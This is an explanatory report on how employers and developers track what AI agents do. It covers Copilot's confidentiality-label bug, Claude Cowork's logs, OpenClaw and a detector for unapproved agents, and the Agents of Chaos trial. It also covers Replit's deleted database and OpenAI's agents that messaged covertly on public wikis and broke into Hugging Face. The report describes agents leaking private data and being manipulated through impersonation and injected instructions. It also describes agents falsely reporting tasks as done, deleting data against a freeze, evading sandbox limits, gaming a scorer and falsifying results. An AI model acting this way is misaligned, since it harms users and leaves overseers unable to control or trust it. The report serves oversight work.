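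In practice the hospital would probably not have checked the mailbox. Unless somebody there had read Korman's post or the press reports, it would have had no reason to doubt the log and would have told the patient, in good faith, that the clerk had never opened the letter.

### Confidential e-mails in 2026

Employers can also restrict what Copilot may use on a person's behalf by attaching a label such as "Confidential" to an e-mail or document and setting a rule that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. Microsoft calls this data loss prevention. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule with a labelled message about a fictional "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference to the project but could not disclose the content, so even a working rule can reveal that a confidential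 message exists.

In early 2026 the rule stopped working in two e-mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Microsoft told customers in notice CW1226324 that a "code issue" let Copilot pick up messages in those folders despite their labels. Other folders appear to have been unaffected. But Sent Items normally keeps a copy of every confidential e-mail an employee sends, and Office365ITPros suggests that Microsoft could easily have tested this case.

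Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft issued its notice on 3 February and began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem, according to alerts seen by the technology site The Stack (*28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*). In the notice, Microsoft mildly described the fault as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages". The notice attracted little attention until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. By 20 February the fix had reached most of the affected systems (TechInformed, 2026). Microsoft later said that it had deployed the update to business customers worldwide.

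Microsoft did not disclose how many customers or e-mails the fault affected, or when it began. The Stack notes that 21 January could be the date of either the change that broke the rule or the first complaint about it.

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) and other outlets that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, since the users had written the messages themselves. But the rule was meant to control what Copilot could process, and it failed to do so. A lawyer who labels a draft to keep it out of an AI tool would get little reassurance from knowing that only she could see the summary. Microsoft also said that its "data protection policies remained intact", which is hard to reconcile with the rule having no effect in two folders for weeks. Microsoft did not answer The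 Stack's questions about whether any data had left customers' organisations or crossed boundaries inside them.

The cause Microsoft gave was an error in ordinary software, not a model ignoring an instruction, so a model that followed instructions more reliably would probably have made no difference. Melissa Ruzzi of the security company AppOmni told TechInformed that a confidential label "doesn't always mean the AI will follow that instruction", which is a fair general warning but describes a different problem from the one Microsoft reported.

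Copilot's audit log is supposed to list each item Copilot read, along with the item's label, so a customer could have searched it for labelled e-mails read since January and worked out its own exposure. It would have had to do so promptly, because under standard retention the last entries from the affected weeks expired in August 2026.

### Claude Cowork, then and now

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It carries out longer tasks with a user's files, either on the user's computer or on Anthropic's servers, where it can keep working after the user closes their laptop. Anthropic first offered it as a research preview, an early version for customers to try.

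During the preview, Anthropic was frank about the lack of records. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026), a help page archived in March, stated that Cowork's activity did not appear in the audit logs, the data exports or the Compliance API, which lets employers download records of how their staff use Claude. Anthropic told customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

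The current version, Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, describes a product with much better records.

| | Preview, March 2026 | Current documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance API | No Cowork activity | Cowork sessions, for Enterprise customers |
| History of work on a user's own computer | Administrators cannot export or manage it | Enterprise administrators can retrieve it but not delete it |
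| Live stream of events for security staff | Available, but no substitute for audit logs | More detailed, but still no substitute |
| Default setting | On for the whole organisation | On, except in organisations with HIPAA settings |

Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* says that each session record includes the user's verified identity, the times, the prompts and responses, and the content of calls to the web and to connected programs. A separate event stream shows an employer which files the agent read or changed. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the stream also shows whether a person or the system approved each action, and investigators can match its events to the session records by a shared account number. Together, the session records and event stream could answer most of the hospital's questions about its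 clerk.

The coverage still has limits. Anthropic announced it as a beta for Enterprise customers. Customers on the cheaper Team plan have the event stream, which Anthropic says does not replace audit logging. For organisations with HIPAA settings switched on, the Compliance API returns only the last 30 days of sessions. A hospital that received a complaint in September about an event in June could not retrieve the session through the API, and would have a record of it only if it had been saving copies. Anthropic's ordinary audit logs go back 180 days but omit chat titles and contents, according to its *Access audit logs*.

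On paper, Copilot in 2025 had better records than Cowork did in its preview. But for an investigator, the gap Anthropic had announced was less dangerous than the one Microsoft kept quiet about. A hospital that read Anthropic's page would know it could not use its logs to prove what Cowork had done, and could keep the agent away from patient data. Microsoft's customers had every reason to treat an empty search result as evidence that no access had occurred.

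### Shared keys and default settings

Copilot at least works under the name of the employee who asked the question. Many companies lose that advantage by letting several programs share one API key. *AI Agents Are Creating an Enterprise Visibility Gap* (August 2026), the consultancy BRG's notice of an interview with its privacy specialist Amy Worley, lists shared keys and features that are on by default as two reasons why organisations cannot tell which agent acted or what data it reached.

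An ordinary company can easily end up in this position. A wholesaler, for example, might create a key so that its billing program can read the customer database. A year later, a programmer needs the same data for a customer-service chatbot and copies the key, because getting a new one approved would take a week. The sales team then copies it for an agent. One night somebody copies 3,000 customer records, and the database log lists every read under "billing". Like the recruitment firm, the company cannot tell which program was responsible. It also hesitates to cancel the key, because that would stop the invoices.

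A separate key for each program would solve most of this, but would still not show which employee had given an agent its task. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork*, a vendor's guide, describes the problem in team chat channels, where Claude works through service accounts and "access follows the channel, not the person". Someone in the channel might get the contents of a file they could not open themselves, and the file host's log would record only the service account.

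Default settings cause a different problem, because an agent can start work before the employer has set up central records of what it does. Cowork is on by default for most organisations, and Anthropic also lets users choose a mode that approves actions automatically, unless an administrator forbids it. But the event stream sends nothing until the customer sets it up, and the customer must also enable the Compliance API if it has not already done so.

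Microsoft's audit service records use of its own assistant, Copilot, without any extra set-up. When Microsoft (2025) announced one-click summaries of e-mail threads in Outlook, on by default even for users without a Copilot licence, it said that the feature worked with its audit tools. For AI applications from other companies, however, Microsoft charges by the number of records and logs nothing until the customer turns on billing. An employer that has not done so will therefore have no record in that log of any unapproved outside agents that its staff have installed.

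## OpenClaw: agents that staff install themselves

The employers who relied on Copilot's incomplete log had bought the assistant and knew it was there. Unapproved agents are those that staff run on work data without their employer's knowledge or consent. The most prominent in early 2026 was OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked Shambaugh. This free program connects a language model of the user's choice to their messages, files and other software, and lets the model act on them.

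Peter Steinberger launched OpenClaw on his own in November 2025, and its popularity surged in January, according to Briefly's *Meta and Other Tech Companies Ban OpenClaw Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, which reposts part of a WIRED report. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network only for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. That number is a poor estimate of how many people used OpenClaw at work, because one person may register several agents and many people will have run them at home.

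### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw's developers say it can read messages, operate a browser, manage files, install its own tools and run shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer (cited in Cisco, 2026). Shapira and colleagues note that on a personal machine it has access by default to every local file, credential and service. On a work laptop, that includes whatever the employee can open. On a home computer, it may also include company email if the employee has signed in to it there.

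OpenClaw can also act when nobody is using it. By default, it prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. Users can schedule other tasks. The agent keeps its instructions and memory in ordinary text files, and it can rewrite all of them.

To do its work, OpenClaw stores many credentials in one place. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester, warned about users who had left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. If the page was misconfigured, a stranger could read the agent's whole configuration file, including every key and token. If an employee made this mistake, the company's logs might later show a thief's actions under the employee's name.

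An attacker can direct an agent without having the keys. Fortune (2026) describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent is likely to read, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the agent follows them. Ben Seri of Zafran Security told the magazine that users liked OpenClaw because it had no restrictions.

### Why an employer may not know it is there

OpenClaw is free, so there is no invoice or contract for anyone to approve. Its activity can also look like the employee's in company logs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains that network monitoring can show an encrypted connection from a laptop to an AI service, but not which program opened it, and may show nothing when the laptop is outside the office.

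Staff may also avoid telling their employer about the agents they install. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. Those figures cover all kinds of AI tools and probably reflect chatbots more than agents.

The invented recruitment firm would have been worse off if its recruiter had installed OpenClaw herself. In the original case, the firm could at least ask the agent's developer for a transcript. With OpenClaw, the agent's instructions and notes would be on the recruiter's laptop, and she would hold the account with the model's developer. The firm couldn't ask her for anything until it learned that the agent existed.

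### Bans and a business version

Some companies acted quickly. Massive, which sells internet proxy tools, warned its staff on 26 January, before any of them had installed OpenClaw, according to its chief executive in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. A Meta executive, speaking anonymously to WIRED, said he had told his own team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) goes further and lists Meta itself among the companies that banned the tool.

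CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* forbade staff to install OpenClaw on any company device or server. The alert also covered the project's earlier names, Moltbot and Clawdbot. It treated Moltbook, the social network, as another name for the same tool, so the company may not have been clear about what it was banning.

A ban works only if staff obey it or the employer can detect violations. LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI*, a French guide for heads of security, warns its readers that adoption by employees may be inevitable, with or without their approval.

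The OECD's AI incident monitor recorded the flaws and bans in an AI-generated summary that does not represent the OECD's official views. In February, NIST announced an AI agent initiative that prioritises identity, authorisation and security, according to Shapira and colleagues. The Australian Signals Directorate advises never giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Both the initiative and the advice concern agents in general, but running OpenClaw with its default settings on a work laptop would go against the Australian advice.

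Lin (2026) acknowledged in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, posted on the project's website on 29 September, that most organisations' IT departments ban such agents by default. Lin based this on feedback from organisations, not a survey, and was announcing a product meant to persuade them to allow the agents. *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka*, an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor, also reports mass bans and attributes them to very weak default settings.

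The new product, OpenClaw Enterprise, is supposed to let a company run agents on its own servers, with firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work and a way to audit what the agents do. OpenAI started it and donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. In September Lin considered it ready for internal pilots and expected version 1.0 before the end of the year. OpenAI and the software company Red Hat were already testing it. OpenAI lists agent identity and observability (the ability to follow what an agent is doing) among the measures it uses to run such agents.

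The business version helps employers that decide to adopt OpenClaw, but it doesn't address copies that staff have already installed. The original is also still being developed, with a new release in October (OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1*).

### Detecting unapproved agents

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published a study of how to find such agents on Windows computers. They divide agents and related software into nine classes and look for six kinds of trace: the program's identity, its behaviour while running, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and signs of past use. The table gives their assessment of three of the six.

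| Class | Example | Program identity | Installation record | Network connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Assistants inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | Strong | Strong | Strong |
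| Browsers with agents | Perplexity Comet | Strong | Strong | Not used |
| Toolkits for building agents | CrewAI | None | Strong | Strong |
| Home-made agents | A short script | None | None | Strong |
| Supporting software | Servers that give agents tools | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Agents that staff write themselves are the hardest to detect from a list of installed software. A few dozen lines of code can call a model and run the commands it returns, and Windows records only that a general-purpose program such as Python ran.

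Behaviour alone does not reliably distinguish agents from ordinary programming tools, which also routinely do things like keeping a connection open to an outside service while running commands. Canale and Soulis call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically but only one connects to an AI service. A rule based only on behaviour must flag both or neither, so their program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program connects to against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services.

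Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one laptop with 12 artificial agents, which connected to AI services or local stand-ins and carried out harmless actions. To check for false alarms, they also ran nine ordinary tasks, three of which were twins of the agents. They ran everything five times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The table counts an agent as detected if the method found it in most of the five runs.

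| Method | Agents detected, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule for common scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score overstates Agent Detector's reliability. The program found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs, and it missed one of those two every time when Canale and Soulis repeated the tests with administrator rights. They had also corrected the program after earlier versions failed some of the same tests, and they say the test is too small to rank the methods. The result on false alarms is more reliable, because the behaviour rules flagged all three twins, as expected from the argument.

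Detection also depends on timing. Agent Detector scanned the artificial agents within seconds of their start, but on a company's laptops it would scan once an hour. When Canale and Soulis scanned an agent that worked in short bursts at 40 random moments, they detected it 15 times, or 38%. If each hourly scan had that chance independently, an agent in use all day would have a 98% chance of appearing in at least one of eight scans. An agent that someone used for an hour to sort a folder of contracts would probably go undetected. The chances of detection are lower still for services that the program can recognise only during the first few minutes of a connection.

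When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice that they must acknowledge and records the acknowledgement. It protects staff by never reading the contents of files or prompts, so an employer can learn from it which agent is on a laptop and under whose account, but not which documents the agent opened or where it sent them.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* looks much more closely at what OpenClaw agents do with private data. In early 2026 Shapira and colleagues set up six agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis, Quinn, Doug and Mira. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who configured it and had authority over it.

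The researchers ran each agent on a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server) with 20 gigabytes of storage, rather than on anyone's own computer. Each agent had an e-mail account, exchanged messages with people and other agents on the chat service Discord, and could run any shell command. It also had OpenClaw's usual memory, with long-term notes and a daily log.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong or an agent behaved unexpectedly, and five in which an attack failed. The agents were less independent than OpenClaw's reputation suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to work alone.

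### Private data and strangers' orders

In one test, the researchers gave Jarvis the mailbox of a fictional owner, Danny, and planted his Social Security number, bank account number and medical details in ordinary messages. A researcher who was not the owner asked for the Social Security number, and Jarvis refused. The researcher then claimed to need help with an urgent project and asked for a list of recent e-mails, followed by their contents. Jarvis supplied everything, including the Social Security number.

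The refusal shows that the agent could recognise the number as private when someone named it, but it failed to apply the same caution to a message that contained the number. A company that tested its agent only with direct requests for secrets could easily conclude that the agent was safe.

A stranger complained that the agent Ash had violated his privacy, received an apology, and said he was running out of time. Ash then gave him a file listing 124 e-mails, most of which had nothing to do with him, followed by the full text of nine. Two other agents, Doug and Mira, let a non-owner list, create and transfer files on their machines. The agents obeyed most such requests unless the requests looked openly harmful, even when obeying did nothing for the owner.

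The agents' identity checks were also weak. A researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner, Chris. Ash detected the impersonation in the channel where they had been talking, because Discord also gives each user a permanent ID number. When the researcher opened a new private channel under the same false name, Ash treated him as Chris. On the researcher's orders, it deleted its instructions, its memory and its notes on past dealings with people.

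Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The document was on a website where he could change it at any time. He added "holidays" with special rules, and Ash followed them, trying to talk other agents into shutting down. Ash removed people from the server because he had put them on a list of banned members. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked. Anyone reading Ash's memory would have found only the link, and the document might have changed since Ash acted on it.

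After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash that a named man was planning violence, and asked it to tell others. Ash e-mailed the false accusation to its contacts within minutes.

The agents did resist some attacks. One refused to forge the sender of an e-mail, and Jarvis would not alter a bank account number in stored messages. An agent also rejected more than a dozen attempts to pass off text as a system command. When Doug and Mira received similar requests for files, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was testing their defences, and Mira became more careful. Such warnings are encouraging, but agents can also talk to each other without people seeing it, as a later case at OpenAI shows.

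A company cannot use the trial to estimate how often its own agents would fail. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures were possible, which takes only one example of each. They did not estimate failure rates or record every failed attempt. They also tested only two models and used an early version of OpenClaw with known bugs.

### Reports that did not match the system

Several agents said they had finished a task when they had not. The clearest example began when Natalie, one of the researchers, e-mailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash revealed on a public Discord channel that a secret existed, while saying it would reply "silently via email only". Natalie then asked it to delete the e-mail.

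Ash had no tool for deleting e-mails. After she pressed it, it proposed resetting its entire e-mail account, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. It reported that the reset was complete and the secret was gone, but it had removed only the e-mail set-up on its own machine, which cut off its access to e-mail. Chris found the message still in the mailbox on the mail provider's website.

The next day Chris asked Ash to summarise its work and post about it. Ash published an account on Moltbook under the heading "Nuclear options work". Someone who read only that post would have been misled about both the e-mail and whether the reset was wise.

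Other statements by Ash were inaccurate in different ways:

| What Ash reported | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| It had deleted the secret | The e-mail was still in the provider's mailbox |
| "The record is gone", about a researcher's personal details | The details were gone from its files but still in the current session |
| "I'm done responding", more than a dozen times | It replied whenever someone new addressed it |
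| "Setup Complete!", after a request to monitor a file | Two programs were running with no instruction ever to stop |

The second row comes from a dispute over a public post in which Ash named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, demanded to be erased from Ash's memory. Ash removed the details from its notes and daily logs and told Alex that the record was gone. Another researcher then showed that Ash could still identify Alex, because editing the files had not changed the text of the current conversation. Ash explained this correctly, but it had already said the record was gone, so the explanation looked like an excuse.

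None of this requires an intention to deceive. The reset did remove the e-mail from Ash's own machine, and Ash may have had no information about the copy elsewhere. Ash did delete Alex's details from the files, and Shapira and colleagues point out that each of its statements in that dispute was defensible on its own. They use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for how the agents behaved, and make no claim about what goes on inside them. The cause makes little difference at first to someone who relies on an agent's report, but it matters later when choosing a fix. Better tools might help an agent that cannot see the mail server, but would not stop one that conceals what it has done.

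### Replit's deleted database

The same problem had already occurred at a real company in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything.

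When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its database queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Its account of the deletion was correct, but its claim that it panicked is weaker evidence because the model produced that explanation afterwards, when questioned.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. It said that a rollback to an earlier state was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, according to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit's own description of the feature as covering "any database changes". Fortune notes that the agent may have made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options.

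The false statement still appeared in news coverage after Lemkin posted on 18 July that the data had come back. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, which quotes a post from 20 July, describes him as having "no ability to roll back the changes".

In the 20 July post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and said the company had backups. Replit began to separate test databases from live ones, and worked on better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. The separation would make a similar deletion less likely regardless of what the agent reports, but none of the announced changes checks whether the agent's statements are true.

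Lemkin later told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it. Most of the story comes from his own posts, published as events unfolded, although Masad confirmed the deletion. The Register also accused the agent of faking data, in a report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

### No record, or only the agent's word

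An employer that discovers OpenClaw on a former employee's laptop may have no record of what the agent did. That gap is serious but obvious, like the one Anthropic announced in Cowork's preview. If the agent's notes are still on the laptop, the employer may read them and stop looking for other evidence too soon.

Those notes have three weaknesses as evidence. The agent may have been wrong when it wrote them, as Ash was about the secret. It can change them later, as Ash did with its daily logs when Alex demanded it. It can also delete them on the orders of someone it mistakes for its owner. A log that the agent cannot change or delete avoids the last two problems, but it avoids the first only if another system writes the entries, because an unaltered entry saying "secret deleted" would still have been false.

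The notes are still worth keeping. They may contain the only copy of an instruction, or show which mailbox or website an investigator should check next. Chris could disprove Ash's report because the mail provider kept its own copy of the mailbox, and Lemkin could disprove what Replit's agent told him by trying the rollback. Both checks were easy once someone thought to make them.

Many false reports will never be checked this way. Suppose a client asks an accountant to delete the client's tax records, and the accountant gives the task to OpenClaw on a work laptop. The agent deletes the copy on the laptop, misses the one in the firm's shared folder, and reports that it has finished. The accountant writes to the client that the records are gone. The firm's files now contain a letter signed by the accountant that is based entirely on the agent's report but does not mention the agent.

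## OpenAI's internal agents in 2026: what the company saw and when

An employer may not know that its staff have installed OpenClaw. OpenAI was in a much better position in 2026, because it had built its agents, ran them on its own computers and stored their written reasoning. The company still took weeks to work out what the agents were doing, and in two incidents someone else published first.

In one incident, agents used a German website to exchange messages. In the other, agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both appear to be internal deployment, in which a developer uses its own models inside the company, often before release. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents, so it did not have to ask another company for their transcripts.

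### Messages on a German wiki

DSEWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 24 May agents began posting lists of links there, according to a timeline on Willison's blog. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and deleted the posts as spam. The agents returned on 16 June and made about 13,000 edits within a week. By 19 June they had detected the deletions and were saving backup copies on pages that the moderator would reach last. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

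Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had given themselves. The agents shared test answers and suggested ways around the limits OpenAI had placed on them. Some posters identified themselves as OpenAI agents, but anyone can write that on an open wiki, and a moderator clearing spam had no way to check.

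Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, somebody at the company may have known about the wiki that month. But the posts would also have stopped if the agents' task had ended.

The researchers who exposed the activity found it in late August. Reuters reports that Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader who now researches AI, were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. With two colleagues, they used the wiki's edit history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted, which let outsiders read the agents' exchanges months later. They published their report on 4 September.

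OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). According to a Reuters report carried by Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks earlier but kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. The company did not immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited.

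An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that incident. That is a fair reason to leave it out of that report, but it does not explain why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere. In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI accepted that its disclosure practices "need to expand", said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework within weeks.

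On 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that researchers had raised their count by at least 12 sites. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and nobody has independently confirmed many of them. OpenAI had at that point acknowledged only the German wiki.

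The volunteers can read what the agents posted but usually cannot tell who was running them, the reverse of the hospital's problem with Copilot.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

The second incident began in OpenAI's research systems. The company trains and tests agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many of these agents could fetch software from one shared internal service. In May, some agents began using that service to leave each other messages. In July, agents taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit security flaws, also left each other messages this way and then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for that test to measure the models' full abilities.

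In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives the dates of the main signals:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message for other agents | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing |
| About 26 May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team | Leaders of the July response remained unaware of the messages |
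| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff | Let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed | Security staff | Rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Removed the intruder and published on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff | Began stopping the tests |
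| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both companies | OpenAI published on 21 July |

In the first message, an agent asked whether any other agent had a file it needed but could not reach. That request was harmless enough, and someone who saw only a few of the later exchanges might have thought even those were just a curiosity.

The alert of 27 June was a better opportunity. The staff who investigated it traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the shared service as an improvised message board, but they advised no need to stop the test. The alert may have been easier to dismiss because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

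A week later, the agents used the service so heavily that it went down. Security staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July they reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuilt service no longer contained the agents' messages, but by 8 July agents had found new ways to reach the internet and write to each other.

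Over the next few days the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some agents also copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

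Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data and did not know which model had powered the attack.

During the investigation, Hugging Face wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an attacker from a victim studying an attack. The company switched to a freely downloadable model on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it said would normally take days.

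On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the break-in had affected its own data.

OpenAI began investigating two days later, after an alert about its agents' activity inside its own research systems. That activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's security tools had not led it to the break-in while it was happening. The company made the connection only because agents had also attacked OpenAI. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, which according to Axios included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

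On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in, and it had found the address of an OpenAI system in its evidence. Neither company could have made this match from its own records alone.

The public learned about the earlier warnings in stages. OpenAI first described the May messages in an August talk in Las Vegas, according to Fortune (2026), which says they began on 7 May. The technical report, published on 26 August, dates the first message to 12 May but also identifies a file that an agent wrote to the shared service on 20 April.

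### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' conduct: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

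Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete in the way the test required. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into using the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about this scorer.

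The agents broke into another company to get around a check they wrongly thought the scorer would make. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to do this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

The agents' reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Objections rarely changed what the agents did, but in one case an agent dropped its proposal to e-mail a researcher to ask for access to a dataset after another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation.

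Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for attempts to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six agents considered it. Some reasoned that reporting the problem was not their job, while others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Another called for urgent containment after finding a private key, but it made the appeal to the other agents on the message board.

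The agent that reported suspected fraud in Anthropic's pharmaceutical simulation had e-mail and an obvious recipient. OpenAI's agents had no comparable channel. With a simple way to contact staff, they might have sent a warning, but a channel alone might not have been enough, because even the agents that noticed they had no way to report did not look for one.

The transcripts are not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents falsified the recorded results of some of their actions. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people. Still, these agents altered results in records that the developer later gave to outside investigators, whereas Ash, the OpenClaw agent, had only edited its own notes.

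The investigation has other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read transcripts that were often millions of words or word fragments long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the researchers say the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

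OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, none of which concerned how the company had responded. The scope excluded the May messages during training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their task. The account of which staff saw which warning therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

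### Why the warnings did not add up

OpenAI had given many research agents the same credential for the shared service, which caused the same confusion as the wholesaler's copied key. Even the agents had trouble telling each other apart. On 13 July one admitted to accidentally impersonating another, and at least 19 agents published digital keys so that others could verify their messages.

The outside researchers had to match messages to transcripts to find out which agent wrote each message. They also had to estimate when most individual actions happened, because the transcripts they received gave only approximate start and end times. On-call staff could hardly have done this work during an alert.

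The shared credential is only part of the explanation, since the staff who handled the June alert did identify the right test. By early July, staff had seen parts of the agents' activity on at least three occasions. In May, an internal team saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission. In June, on-call staff saw the message board and linked it to a hacking test. In July, security staff saw that somebody had taken control of the shared service. Together, these findings showed agents co-operating to get past their restrictions.

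OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or recognize the significance of the messages. They treated the outage as a security flaw, closed the route the intruder had used and let the tests resume. This was a reasonable response to faulty software, but it did little about agents that would look for another route.

OpenAI adds that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may require several specialist teams. A security engineer may see a misused service where an expert on model behaviour would see agents learning to work together.

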